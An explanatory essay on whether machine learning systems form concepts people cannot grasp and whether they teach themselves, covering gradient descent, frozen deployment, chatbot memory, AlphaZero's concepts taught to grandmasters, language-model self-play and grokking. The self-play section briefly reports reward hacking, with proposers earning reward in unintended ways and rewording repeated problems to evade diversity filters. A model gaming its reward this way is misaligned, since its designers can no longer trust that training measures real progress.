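# Whether machine learning systems form concepts people cannot understand, and how far they teach themselves

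## What training, deployment, "concept" and "self-learning" mean

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs get their behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer writes. An engineer sets up a formula with adjustable numbers, supplies examples, and runs a procedure that changes the numbers until the formula does well on the examples. Chatbots, image recognisers and the strongest chess programs are all made this way. A large model has billions of these numbers, and nobody picks their final values by hand. Many people have concluded from this that such systems form ideas no human could inspect or put into words, and that they teach themselves and go on doing so after release.

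A recent version of the first claim comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 160 years. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and published the proof only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, called the result "basically incomprehensible" because it runs to millions of lines of code and no paper explains them. A sceptic would reply that a text can be unreadable without containing any idea that people couldn't understand. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, reports that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that called for a new branch or style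 of mathematics, though Zador is not a mathematician and the proof is very new. Better support for the sceptic comes from a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which the AI company OpenAI announced in October 2026 and which number theorists have since worked through. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), they found no new concepts in it, only hidden connections between old ones. Alpöge also expects most of the Riemann proof's length to turn out to be unnecessary.

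The best-known example of the second claim is a 2023 broadcast of the American television programme *60 Minutes*. The transcript, published by CBS News as *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, refers to "machines that can teach themselves superhuman skills". The correspondent, Scott Pelley, said that a Google language model called PaLM had "adapted on its own" to Bengali, which he said it was not trained to know. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that PaLM's training data did include Bengali, BuzzFeed News reported. The Daily Beast, citing Google's own datasheet, put the amount at roughly 194 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

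The clip has since gone viral again. NDTV, reporting its return, made the milder claim that nobody had trained the model specifically to translate Bengali. That may well be true, but it does not mean that the model learned Bengali by itself. Broad training on text that includes Bengali can produce the ability to translate it, even if nobody aimed for that, and the result may surprise the engineers.

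### One training step, worked through

A model is a function that takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. Software converts text into this form by replacing each token with a number. The model's designers leave some of the numbers inside the function, called weights, to be set by training.

The smallest possible model has one weight, w, and predicts wx for an input x. Suppose w starts at 1 and the training data contain a single example, in which x is 2 and the right answer, called the target, is 6. The model predicts 1 × 2 = 2. The square of the gap between prediction and target, (2 − 6)² = 16, measures how bad that prediction is.

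Training now needs to know which way to move w. The gradient gives the answer. It is the rate at which the error changes as w increases, and for this error it equals 2x(wx − target), which here is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the error. Training therefore moves w against the gradient, by an amount that depends on a step size, here 0.1:

new w = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6

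The prediction becomes 2.6 × 2 = 5.2 and the squared error falls from 16 to 0.64. A second step brings w to 2.92 and the error to about 0.026. Further steps bring w as close to 3 as needed. Training a large model repeats this operation on billions of weights at once, each with its own gradient.

The popular picture is right that nobody typed in 2.6, but an engineer decided that 2 goes with 6, that the squared gap counts as the error, that the model multiplies its input by a single weight, how large each step is and when to stop. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would have moved w past the answer to 5.8 and nearly doubled the error, to 31.36. If the data also included an input of 0 with a target of 1, no value of w could fit it, because any number times zero is zero. Someone would have to change the architecture, which is the form of the function, to give it a second weight. The choice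 of error also affects the result. If three examples pair the same input with the targets 6, 6 and 12, training on the squared gap leads to a prediction of 8, the average, while training on the plain gap leads to 6, the middle value. To decide when to stop, engineers commonly set some examples aside and end the training when the error on those no longer falls.

The roboticist Brooks (2017) complained that people who hear that a machine has learned something picture a person learning it, and overlook the "human preparation by researchers or engineers" behind it. Brooks listed a custom structure for each new kind of problem as part of that preparation, but this item is now out of date. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, describes how one design, the transformer, handles images as well as text, with changes only to how the input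 enters. People still choose the data and the error measure.

In machine learning, "prediction" refers to any output of a model, whether or not it concerns the future. The essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* argues that this usage misleads outsiders, especially policy makers. The word "learning" misleads in a similar way.

### The life of a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Krishnamurthy puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, and gives a simplified example with three. After the words "The dog chased", the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.66, "ball" 0.24 and "car" 0.10. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 0.42 if the next token in the training text is "cat", and about 2.3 if it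 is "car". Training then adjusts the weights, as in the one-weight example, to make the actual next token a little more probable.

The first and longest stage, pretraining, does this over a collection of documents that typically totals between one and twenty trillion tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word of each document serves as the target. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and the name has probably helped spread the idea that machines teach themselves. People wrote nearly all of the text, and engineers at the company selected it.

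After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. The company then fine-tunes it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good replies. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from a second model that engineers have trained to match paid annotators' judgements of which answer is better. Krishnamurthy describes this version as maximising the score minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its earlier version. For mathematics and programming, the scores can come from an ordinary program that checks the final answer or runs the code, and gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

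After training, the company deploys the model, which means releasing it with its weights fixed. To write a reply, the model computes probabilities for the next token, software uses them to draw a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This doesn't change the weights, however long the conversation gets. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) opens by describing the normal process as "trained once, frozen and deployed".

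To make a new version, the company trains further from a saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, or starts from the beginning, and then swaps the new weights in. Krishnamurthy puts the interval between updates at weeks to months. Some updates are more frequent, and the makers of one coding model retrain it every few hours on its users' reactions. To someone who uses a chatbot every day, the replacement can look like the same system learning, particularly when the product keeps its name.

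Some researchers regard the freeze as a defect. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they argue that the world is too complex for any model to capture permanently, so its approximations need constant updating. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge when a model trains on something new, "totally curable". Whether or not Sutton is right, the company's purpose is evidence that released AI models do not already keep learning.

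### Why a chatbot seems to remember

Many chatbots bring up facts from a user's earlier conversations, usually because software around the model saved those facts as text and gave them to the model again. For example, if a user mentions a peanut allergy on Monday, the software might save the line "User is allergic to peanuts." When the user opens a new conversation on Thursday and asks for a recipe, the software places that line before the request, and the model continues the combined text. A model's context is all the text it receives for a task, including saved notes.

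The mechanism closely resembles retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Krishnamurthy points out that this does not change the weights. Deleting the note therefore deletes the memory, and a second user of the same weights gets no benefit from it. A change to the weights, by contrast, would affect everyone served by that copy of the model, and users would have no file to erase. Contexts also have a limited length (typically about 100,000 tokens, in Krishnamurthy's account), and text that falls outside the limit stops influencing the output. People describe this as the model "forgetting", though its weights have not changed.

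Companies may also use conversations to train later versions of a model, which is slower but does change the weights. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) describes both this training and the memory feature. Contractors read real conversations, sometimes with summaries from the memory feature as background. Switching off the setting called "Improve the model for everyone" does not by itself remove earlier eligible chats.

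People can mistake using a chatbot for training it. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Their AI Children Never Had to Go to School* describes two women at a conference who had been giving a chatbot homework in English, mathematics and biology, using questions from television documentaries. They were proud of their "AI children" and took offence when a vendor said the model would already know much of the material. The homework may have left notes behind, and it certainly lengthened the context, but the biology was already in the model's weights from training.

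### Four things that "self-learning" can mean

Brooks calls "learning" a suitcase word, a term he borrows from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for words that carry many different meanings. Learning to use chopsticks, for example, is quite different from learning the tune of a new song. When applied to machines, "self-learning" has at least four meanings.

The oldest meaning is *learning without human examples*. A chess program can improve by playing against itself, called self-play, with only the rules and the final result to guide it. Its weights change a great deal during training, in a setting that engineers built, but they normally stop changing when the program goes into use.

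*Adapting within a task* needs no training. A language model given the lines "2 → 4" and "3 → 9", then "5 →", will very probably answer 25. It picks up the rule from the examples in its context without any change to its weights, and the adaptation is gone in a new conversation that lacks those lines. Researchers call this in-context learning. The Bengali broadcast makes the most sense as a garbled report of a case where a few prompts brought out an ability the model had already gained in training.

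A company can also *retrain a model on its use*, as the makers of the coding model do every few hours. The training data comes from users' behaviour, and the company decides which reactions count as good, runs the training and releases the updated model.

Finally, a model may *change its own weights*. Until recently this was mostly speculation. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own mistakes and edited the weights behind them without using gradients. Its accuracy on 490 problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 percentage points. *Self-WSP* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which one model alternates between editing its weights and using them. The editing model chooses one or two blocks of weights from a catalogue of 318, is shown statistics and up to 64 of the values, and chooses one of seven permitted operations to apply. Software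 first tests each edit on a copy, using two separate batches of practice questions. The researchers supplied the catalogue, the operations and the test.

In public statements, speakers seldom say which of these they mean. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told an audience in 2025 that "the computers are now doing self-improvement." City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* presented this as a description of systems already learning and planning without human input. In an unofficial transcript, *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, the words are part of a forecast that Schmidt attributes to people in San Francisco and calls the San Francisco Consensus. Even as a forecast, the sentence could refer to a model that practises on tasks a program can mark, one that edits its weights, or one that helps engineers write the code for its successor, and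 each claim would need different evidence.

### Activations, features and concepts

A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes in turning a particular input into an output, and it computes them anew for each input. After its first training step, the one-weight model has a weight of 2.6 whatever the input, so an input of 2 produces the value 5.2 and an input of 3 produces 7.8.

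In a language model, the activations are long lists of numbers. Llama 3, a model from Meta, turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, and every layer then computes a new list from the ones before it. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton, one of the founders of the field, explains that with bare symbols, a computer can tell only whether two of them are the same or different. When words are lists of numbers, the list for "cat" can be close to the list for "dog" and far from the list for "treaty", so a program can measure similarity in meaning as the distance between lists.

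A feature is a pattern in the activations that responds to some property of the input. If certain activations rise together whenever the text is in French, that pattern is a feature for French. A concept is a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and can in principle be passed to another learner. The fork in chess, where one piece attacks two others at once, is a concept because it helps a player choose moves and a coach can teach it. A pattern that tracked whether a sentence had an even number of letters would be a feature, but it most likely wouldn't help with any task.

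### What a probe can and cannot establish

Researchers usually check whether a concept is present in a model by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations. To test for the past tense, for example, a researcher collects and labels 2,000 sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present. The researcher runs them through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and records one layer's activations for each sentence. The probe computes a weighted sum of those activations and classifies the sentence as past if the sum is positive and present otherwise. The researcher trains the probe's weights on 1,500 of the sentences and tests it on the other 500, where guessing would get about half right. A score of 95 per cent would mean that the layer contains information about tense in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A careful researcher will also train the same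 probe on shuffled labels, to check that it is not simply powerful enough to memorise any labels it is given.

But the model may not use the information. Suppose a layer has only two activations, a and b, where b follows the tense exactly, and the model's output is 3a + 0b. A probe on this layer will detect the tense without error, yet changing b would not change the output. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activations in the direction the probe found, then run the rest of the model and see whether its answers change as they should.

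A failed probe is also weak evidence that a concept is absent. Suppose a concept is present exactly when one of two activations is positive and the other negative. No weighted sum of the two can separate those cases from the rest, so a simple probe will score poorly, even though a slightly more complicated classifier would find the concept. People also have to label the sentences before a probe can train on them, so an ordinary probe can test only for concepts that people already have. This makes it a poor tool for finding the concepts that the popular claim is about.

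### Three senses of "incommunicable"

A concept inside a machine might be *unnamed*, meaning that no word for it exists, *unlocated*, meaning that present tools cannot find it in the model, or *unteachable*, meaning that people could not learn it even with help. Being unnamed is very different from being unteachable, though popular accounts treat the first as if it were the last. A missing name is easy to supply, since anyone who can point at enough examples can coin a word. An unlocated concept may be quite familiar to people, like the one that could not be found with a weighted sum, and a better tool may find it next year. Calling a concept unteachable is a claim about people, so examining the model cannot settle it. It would take evidence that capable people failed to learn the concept despite having a good explanation, practice and time.

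People do not understand how the Riemann proof fits together, although its steps are neither unlocated nor inexpressible. The whole proof is in a public file, outside the model, and Lean spells out each step. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, gives its length as 17 million lines, which no human has read through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would withhold the word "proof" from anything that people cannot share and gain insight from. Their argument is about what mathematics is for, and it leaves open whether people could come to understand this proof, as does Buzzard's "at the minute". Experts had begun to get answers about the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, but nobody can yet tell how much shorter the 17-million-line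 Riemann proof will become. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants the profession to give more credit for digesting proofs, through which a theorem acquires "its right proof rather than its first proof".

"New" is also ambiguous. When training brings w to 3, the model has arrived at multiplication by three, which is new only to the model, just as Bengali was new only to PaLM. Such cases can show that a training method can reach an idea that nobody programmed in, but they are not evidence of ideas beyond human reach. A concept is new to people only if nobody has had it before, and the only way to find out is to search what people have written and ask those who know the subject. A concept can also be partly new. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist whose techniques the quasi-Riemann proof relied on, described the proof to Quanta Magazine as "a surprising synthesis of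 well-known ideas", so it combined known ideas in a new way. Concepts that are new to people may still be easy to teach, like negative numbers and the fork in chess, which were both new once.

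## AlphaZero's chess ideas and the grandmasters who learned them

Chess is a good place to look for ideas that no person has had, because players have recorded their games and theories for centuries and programs have long been stronger than any human player. For about two decades after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, the best programs depended on chess knowledge that people had written into them. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had almost none of this knowledge built in and overtook those programs in 2017. It has become a standard example of a machine that taught itself, and researchers have since tested whether top players can learn some of its ideas.

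### How AlphaZero trained

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a repeating loop. A neural network (a model built from many layers of weighted sums) guides a search, the search chooses the moves, and training changes the network's weights after the game ends.

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move. It also returns a number, v, that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, on a scale where a win is +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

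Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations, one after another, and stores them as a tree of positions. The search favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good predicted results, and that it has seldom tried. The program then picks its move at random, with each move's probability proportional to the number of continuations that began with it. Because the search looks ahead, these counts are usually a better guide to good moves than the network's initial probabilities. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules of chess determine the result.

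Training then changes the weights so that v moves towards the result and the move probabilities move towards the search's counts. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the error for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result, p is the network's probability for a move, π is the share of continuations that went through that move, and the sum runs over all the moves.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and predicts a result v of 0.1. Of the 800 continuations, 200 go through A, 560 through B and 40 through C, so the shares are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The player to move goes on to win, so z is 1. The first part of the error is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second part is about 1.09, and would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the shares exactly. A training step therefore raises v and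 shifts probability from A and C to B. The next search starts from these improved estimates, so it produces better shares for the network to match.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess and completed 700,000 training steps in nine hours. After about four hours, it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Training was this fast because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips played the games in parallel. A single chip would have needed about five years.

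### What people supplied and what they left out

Silver and colleagues list the chess knowledge they built into AlphaZero. It had the complete rules, which the search used to generate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it. The network's inputs and outputs were shaped like a chessboard, with extra inputs for details such as castling rights and repeated positions. The typical number of legal moves determined how much randomness the program added to its search, and games that went on too long counted as draws. People also designed everything not specific to chess: the network's architecture, the search method, the error formula, the size of the training steps and the hardware.

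AlphaZero learned chess without human games or the principles people have drawn from them. Stockfish, by contrast, had values for each piece, measures of king safety and pawn structure, a book of openings and a table of solved endgames. AlphaZero had to find substitutes for all of these, and often arrived at what people already knew. During training, it came to play each of the 12 most popular human openings frequently. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts had also appeared in the network's activations.

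AlphaZero was self-taught in the sense that it learned without human examples. It produced its own examples of good play, but people had defined the game and designed the learning procedure. The rules were unusually helpful because they let the program try out any move without consequences and settled the result of all 44 million games beyond dispute. Few tasks outside board games have rules like these.

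The most famous surprising move by a machine came in 2016, when AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, astonished the Go champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with move 37 of the second game. But AlphaGo had first learned from databases of human games, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, and only its successor AlphaGo Zero relied on self-play alone. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that a machine can surprise experts, but not of what machines do without human examples. A single move is also not yet a concept, since a player may admire it without knowing when to try something similar.

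### Searching the network for new ideas

Most studies of chess networks look for concepts that people already have. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Their probes detected ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". They may be right, but a probe's low score is weak evidence that an idea is absent, and probes depend on human labels.

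Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used AlphaZero's own search to find concepts without labels. For any position, the search selects one line of play over others. If an idea explains that choice, something in the activations should be consistently higher along the selected line than along the rejected ones, or lower if the idea is to avoid something. The researchers looked for the simplest pattern that separates the selected lines from the rejected ones.

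Suppose a layer has only three activations. Along the preferred line they are (2, 5, 1) after one move and (3, 4, 1) after two, and along the rejected line they are (1, 5, 1) and then (1, 6, 0). A candidate concept is a list of three multipliers, and its score for a position is the weighted sum of the activations. The preferred line must score higher at each step by some margin, say at least 1, so that a list of zeros fails. The list (2, 1, 4) meets the condition, with scores of 13 against 11 and then 14 against 8. So does (1, 0, 0), with 2 against 1 and then 3 against 1. The method selects the list with the smallest sum of absolute values, which here is (1, 0, 0), so the concept uses only the first activation. The real layers had up to 16,384 activations, and the comparison included rejected lines that left the preferred one at later moves.

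To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 61 per cent. Many of the resulting patterns were still useless because they described something players already knew or fitted only one position, so the researchers applied two filters to remove them.

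One filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers collected positions that fitted the concept. For the student, they used an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than a fifth of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the first student's gain did not come merely from copying a stronger player. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

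The other filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and worked out which patterns of activation each set could produce. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

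A concept counts as "novel" here if it is poorly represented in a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network encodes them. A plan that grandmasters know but dislike would also be missing from their games, and could therefore count as novel. The overall difference between AlphaZero's games and the human games was also modest. In the layer where the researchers found most room for new concepts, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857. If a concept passes the filter, people probably rarely play that way, but chess players would have to judge whether anyone had already thought of it.

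### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts in three phases with four of the world's best players, including former world champions and the champion of the time. Each player first looked for the best continuation in a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases and never labelled the concepts. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that the players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third.

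Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles over three phases, or 12 to 16 in each phase. The preprint gives the scores as percentages, and the journal version gives the counts, which show that 42 per cent was 5 out of 12.

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

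Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 after, a gain of 11 puzzles, 5 of which came from one player. The journal version gives the fourth player's score in the last phase as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16, as does the preprint's figure of 44 per cent.

### A bishop move that seems to waste time

In one of the puzzles, White has a bishop to bring into play on move nine. The grandmaster put it on e3, near the centre, as most textbooks would recommend. AlphaZero puts it on g5, further up the board. If Black then attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, so it takes two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one.

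White benefits from having the black pawn on h6. Black castles, placing the king behind that pawn, and the two sides exchange pieces in the centre until White's queen stands on d4. A black knight then moves to g4, and a bishop threatens the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count White has given up 9 points for 6, and there is no immediate checkmate. But the pawn's advance has left Black's king exposed, and White can build an attack slowly. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better with the pawn on h6 and would be losing if it were still on h7.

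A club player can follow this once someone has pointed it out. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. The new part seems to be spending a move to provoke a small weakness so that a long-term queen sacrifice works several moves later. As in the quasi-Riemann proof, the novelty is in combining old ideas.

The concept behind the puzzle is harder to state. Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move and leads to a pawn advance in front of White's own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The researchers can locate the concept in the network, and they describe its theme as using tactical threats to improve the placement of one's pieces, but they admit that it is not clear exactly what unites the examples. The grandmaster who studied this concept still went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, and so seems to have learned part of it from examples.

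Players' scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts the researchers tested, stayed level on three and fell on two. In one case that Schut and colleagues discuss in the preprint, a player found the pawn move g4 before any teaching, but afterward missed the pawn move a4 in a new puzzle for the same concept. That concept may still be teachable, because the player had only about an hour to study several concepts, had no explanation in words, and could not use AlphaZero to see what would happen after a different move. The researchers suggest that future studies give players unlimited time and let them explore moves this way.

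### How far the result can be trusted

The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from learning that the answers in this test tended to be strange. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players look for unusual moves anyway, which is plausible but untested. They had controlled for a similar problem with the networks by training one student network on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters studying random positions would have been the equivalent, though few world champions are available to recruit.

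The numbers are also so small that a few easier puzzles in the third phase could affect the result. The researchers report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could move the average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too low, because if scores rose on eight concepts, were level on three, fell on two and went up by 11 puzzles in total, the usual formula gives at least about 0.32. The gain would probably still pass a conventional significance test, but by a much smaller margin. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

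An answer was marked correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a sensible test of whether players had learned AlphaZero's ideas, and AlphaZero is much stronger than they are, but the other moves were not necessarily bad. According to the preprint, a right move with the wrong reasoning also counted as wrong. This reduces the effect of lucky guesses but makes the scores depend more on the judgement of whoever read the players' notes.

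The filter for teachability is the study's biggest limitation as a test of whether machines have ideas beyond human reach. The grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker network had already learned from examples, so the study does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could never learn. The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts, but that figure includes concepts people already knew and patterns that fitted only one position. The method also finds only concepts that a weighted sum of activations can express. The study is still good evidence against the view that people cannot understand anything a superhuman program knows, since they could probably learn at least some of it.

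### Self-play for language models

Several groups have tried to improve language models through self-play, the method that worked in chess. A language model has no opponent and no final score, so these systems usually pair a proposer, which invents problems, with a solver, which attempts them. Often both are the same model with different instructions.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a system of this kind around short computer programs. The model might write a program that sorts a list and returns the second item, along with the input [7, 3, 5]. Python runs the program and gets 5. The solver is then given one of three tasks. It may have to predict the output from the program and input, or find any input that produces 5, such as [5, 1, 9]. Or it may see some inputs and outputs with a short description, and have to write a program that also works on unseen examples.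 Python checks each answer.

The proposer's reward depends on how hard the problem is for the solver. If the solver always succeeds or always fails, the reward is zero, since neither case gives the solver much to learn from. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so a problem solved in 2 of 8 attempts earns 0.75 and one solved in 6 of 8 earns 0.25. As the solver improves, old problems stop earning a reward and the proposer has to find harder ones.

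After training on exercises it made up itself, a model with 7 billion weights, already specialised in programming, raised its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. It beat the best comparable model, which had trained on human-selected problems, by 1.8 points. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, even though all the practice was on code.

"Zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the exercises in this stage of training. AlphaZero began with random weights, whereas this model had already been through pretraining, and its gains depended heavily on that head start. Versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama 3.1, which started from a much lower score, gained only 3.2, less than it gained from training on human-selected problems. Zhao and colleagues also chose the three types of task, wrote the instructions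 and the reward rule, banned programs that could damage the system, and rejected any program that gave different outputs when run twice. They supplied one example program, which returns its input, though they note that the model could have started without it.

More recent systems leave more of this work to the model. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer explores a simulated environment and writes both the task and the test for success, such as whether a certain entry now appears in a database. People still provide the environment whose state the test checks. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses self-play for programming and for proofs in Lean, and rewards the proposer for problems that move the solver's weights in a useful direction. For programming, it judges usefulness with a fixed outside set of problems with known solutions, so the reward still depends on outside data. *Scaling Large Reasoning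 Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the model takes over the choice of tasks while the environment and the checker "remain externally supplied".

Some systems do without an outside check on each answer. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares several of them. Agent0 has the solver answer a question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. If 6 of 10 attempts give 12, the model trains towards 12, even if the correct answer is 15. SPICE takes its questions and reference answers from documents, and R-Few uses labelled examples. Removing the checker is attractive because much of what people want from language models, such as good writing or a promising scientific hypothesis, has no clear test of success like checkmate in chess. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) finds that self-play research is still concentrated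 in areas such as programming and mathematics, where software can mark the answers.

Self-play is also less stable for language models than it was for chess. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which training collapses by default if either the filter on training data or the reward's grounding in reality fails. Long runs can also stop improving without collapsing. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes this to reward hacking, in which the proposer learns to earn its reward in a way its designers did not intend. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a proposer avoids repeating problems within a batch but returns to them a few batches later, or rewords a problem without changing the reasoning needed to solve it.

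## The addition method a small network found for itself

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had to learn them from examples, because nobody could say exactly what each idea was. But *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the complete method that a much smaller network used to add numbers, which nobody had programmed. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its output.

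### Memorising first, generalising much later

The network's task was modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. Clocks work this way, with a modulus of 12. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, and dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

Researchers make addition harder for a network by replacing each number with a separate symbol, with no digits and no order. The network gets part of the addition table, with entries such as K + R = B, and has to fill in the rest.

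In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables like this. In their best-known example, a network trained on half of the table for division with a modulus of 97. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed almost no improvement for 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly everything right. They called this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

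The delay was longest when the network had barely enough examples. On one task, when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing another 1 per cent made training 40 to 50 per cent longer. With plenty of examples, the scores on the two parts of the table rose more or less together. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, the jump never came, and the networks only memorised, even with 95 per cent of the table.

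Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do addition with a modulus of 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised the answers for those pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. It had never been trained on those almost 9,000 sums, so it had to be working out the answers somehow.

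### Addition by angles

On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees further round than the last. So 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Added together, they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. Adding angles gives the right hour without dividing by 12 because a full turn leads back to the same position.

The network did something very similar. Nanda and colleagues found that it turned each number into the cosine and sine of an angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then combined them using two identities from school trigonometry:

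cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, they are about −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is the position of 2 o'clock, so multiplying and adding was enough to find it.

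To turn this position into an answer, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. On the 12-hour clock, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins. For numbers a and b, a modulus P and a possible answer c, the general formula is

score = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / P)

where 2π is a full turn and k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to P go round the circle. An ordinary clock has a P of 12 and a k of 1. For the right answer, a + b − c is zero or a multiple of P, so the score is 1.

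With 113 positions on the circle, one frequency isn't very reliable. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a tiny error could put one of them ahead. The network therefore added up the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer eight places away scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and this wrong one only about 1.4.

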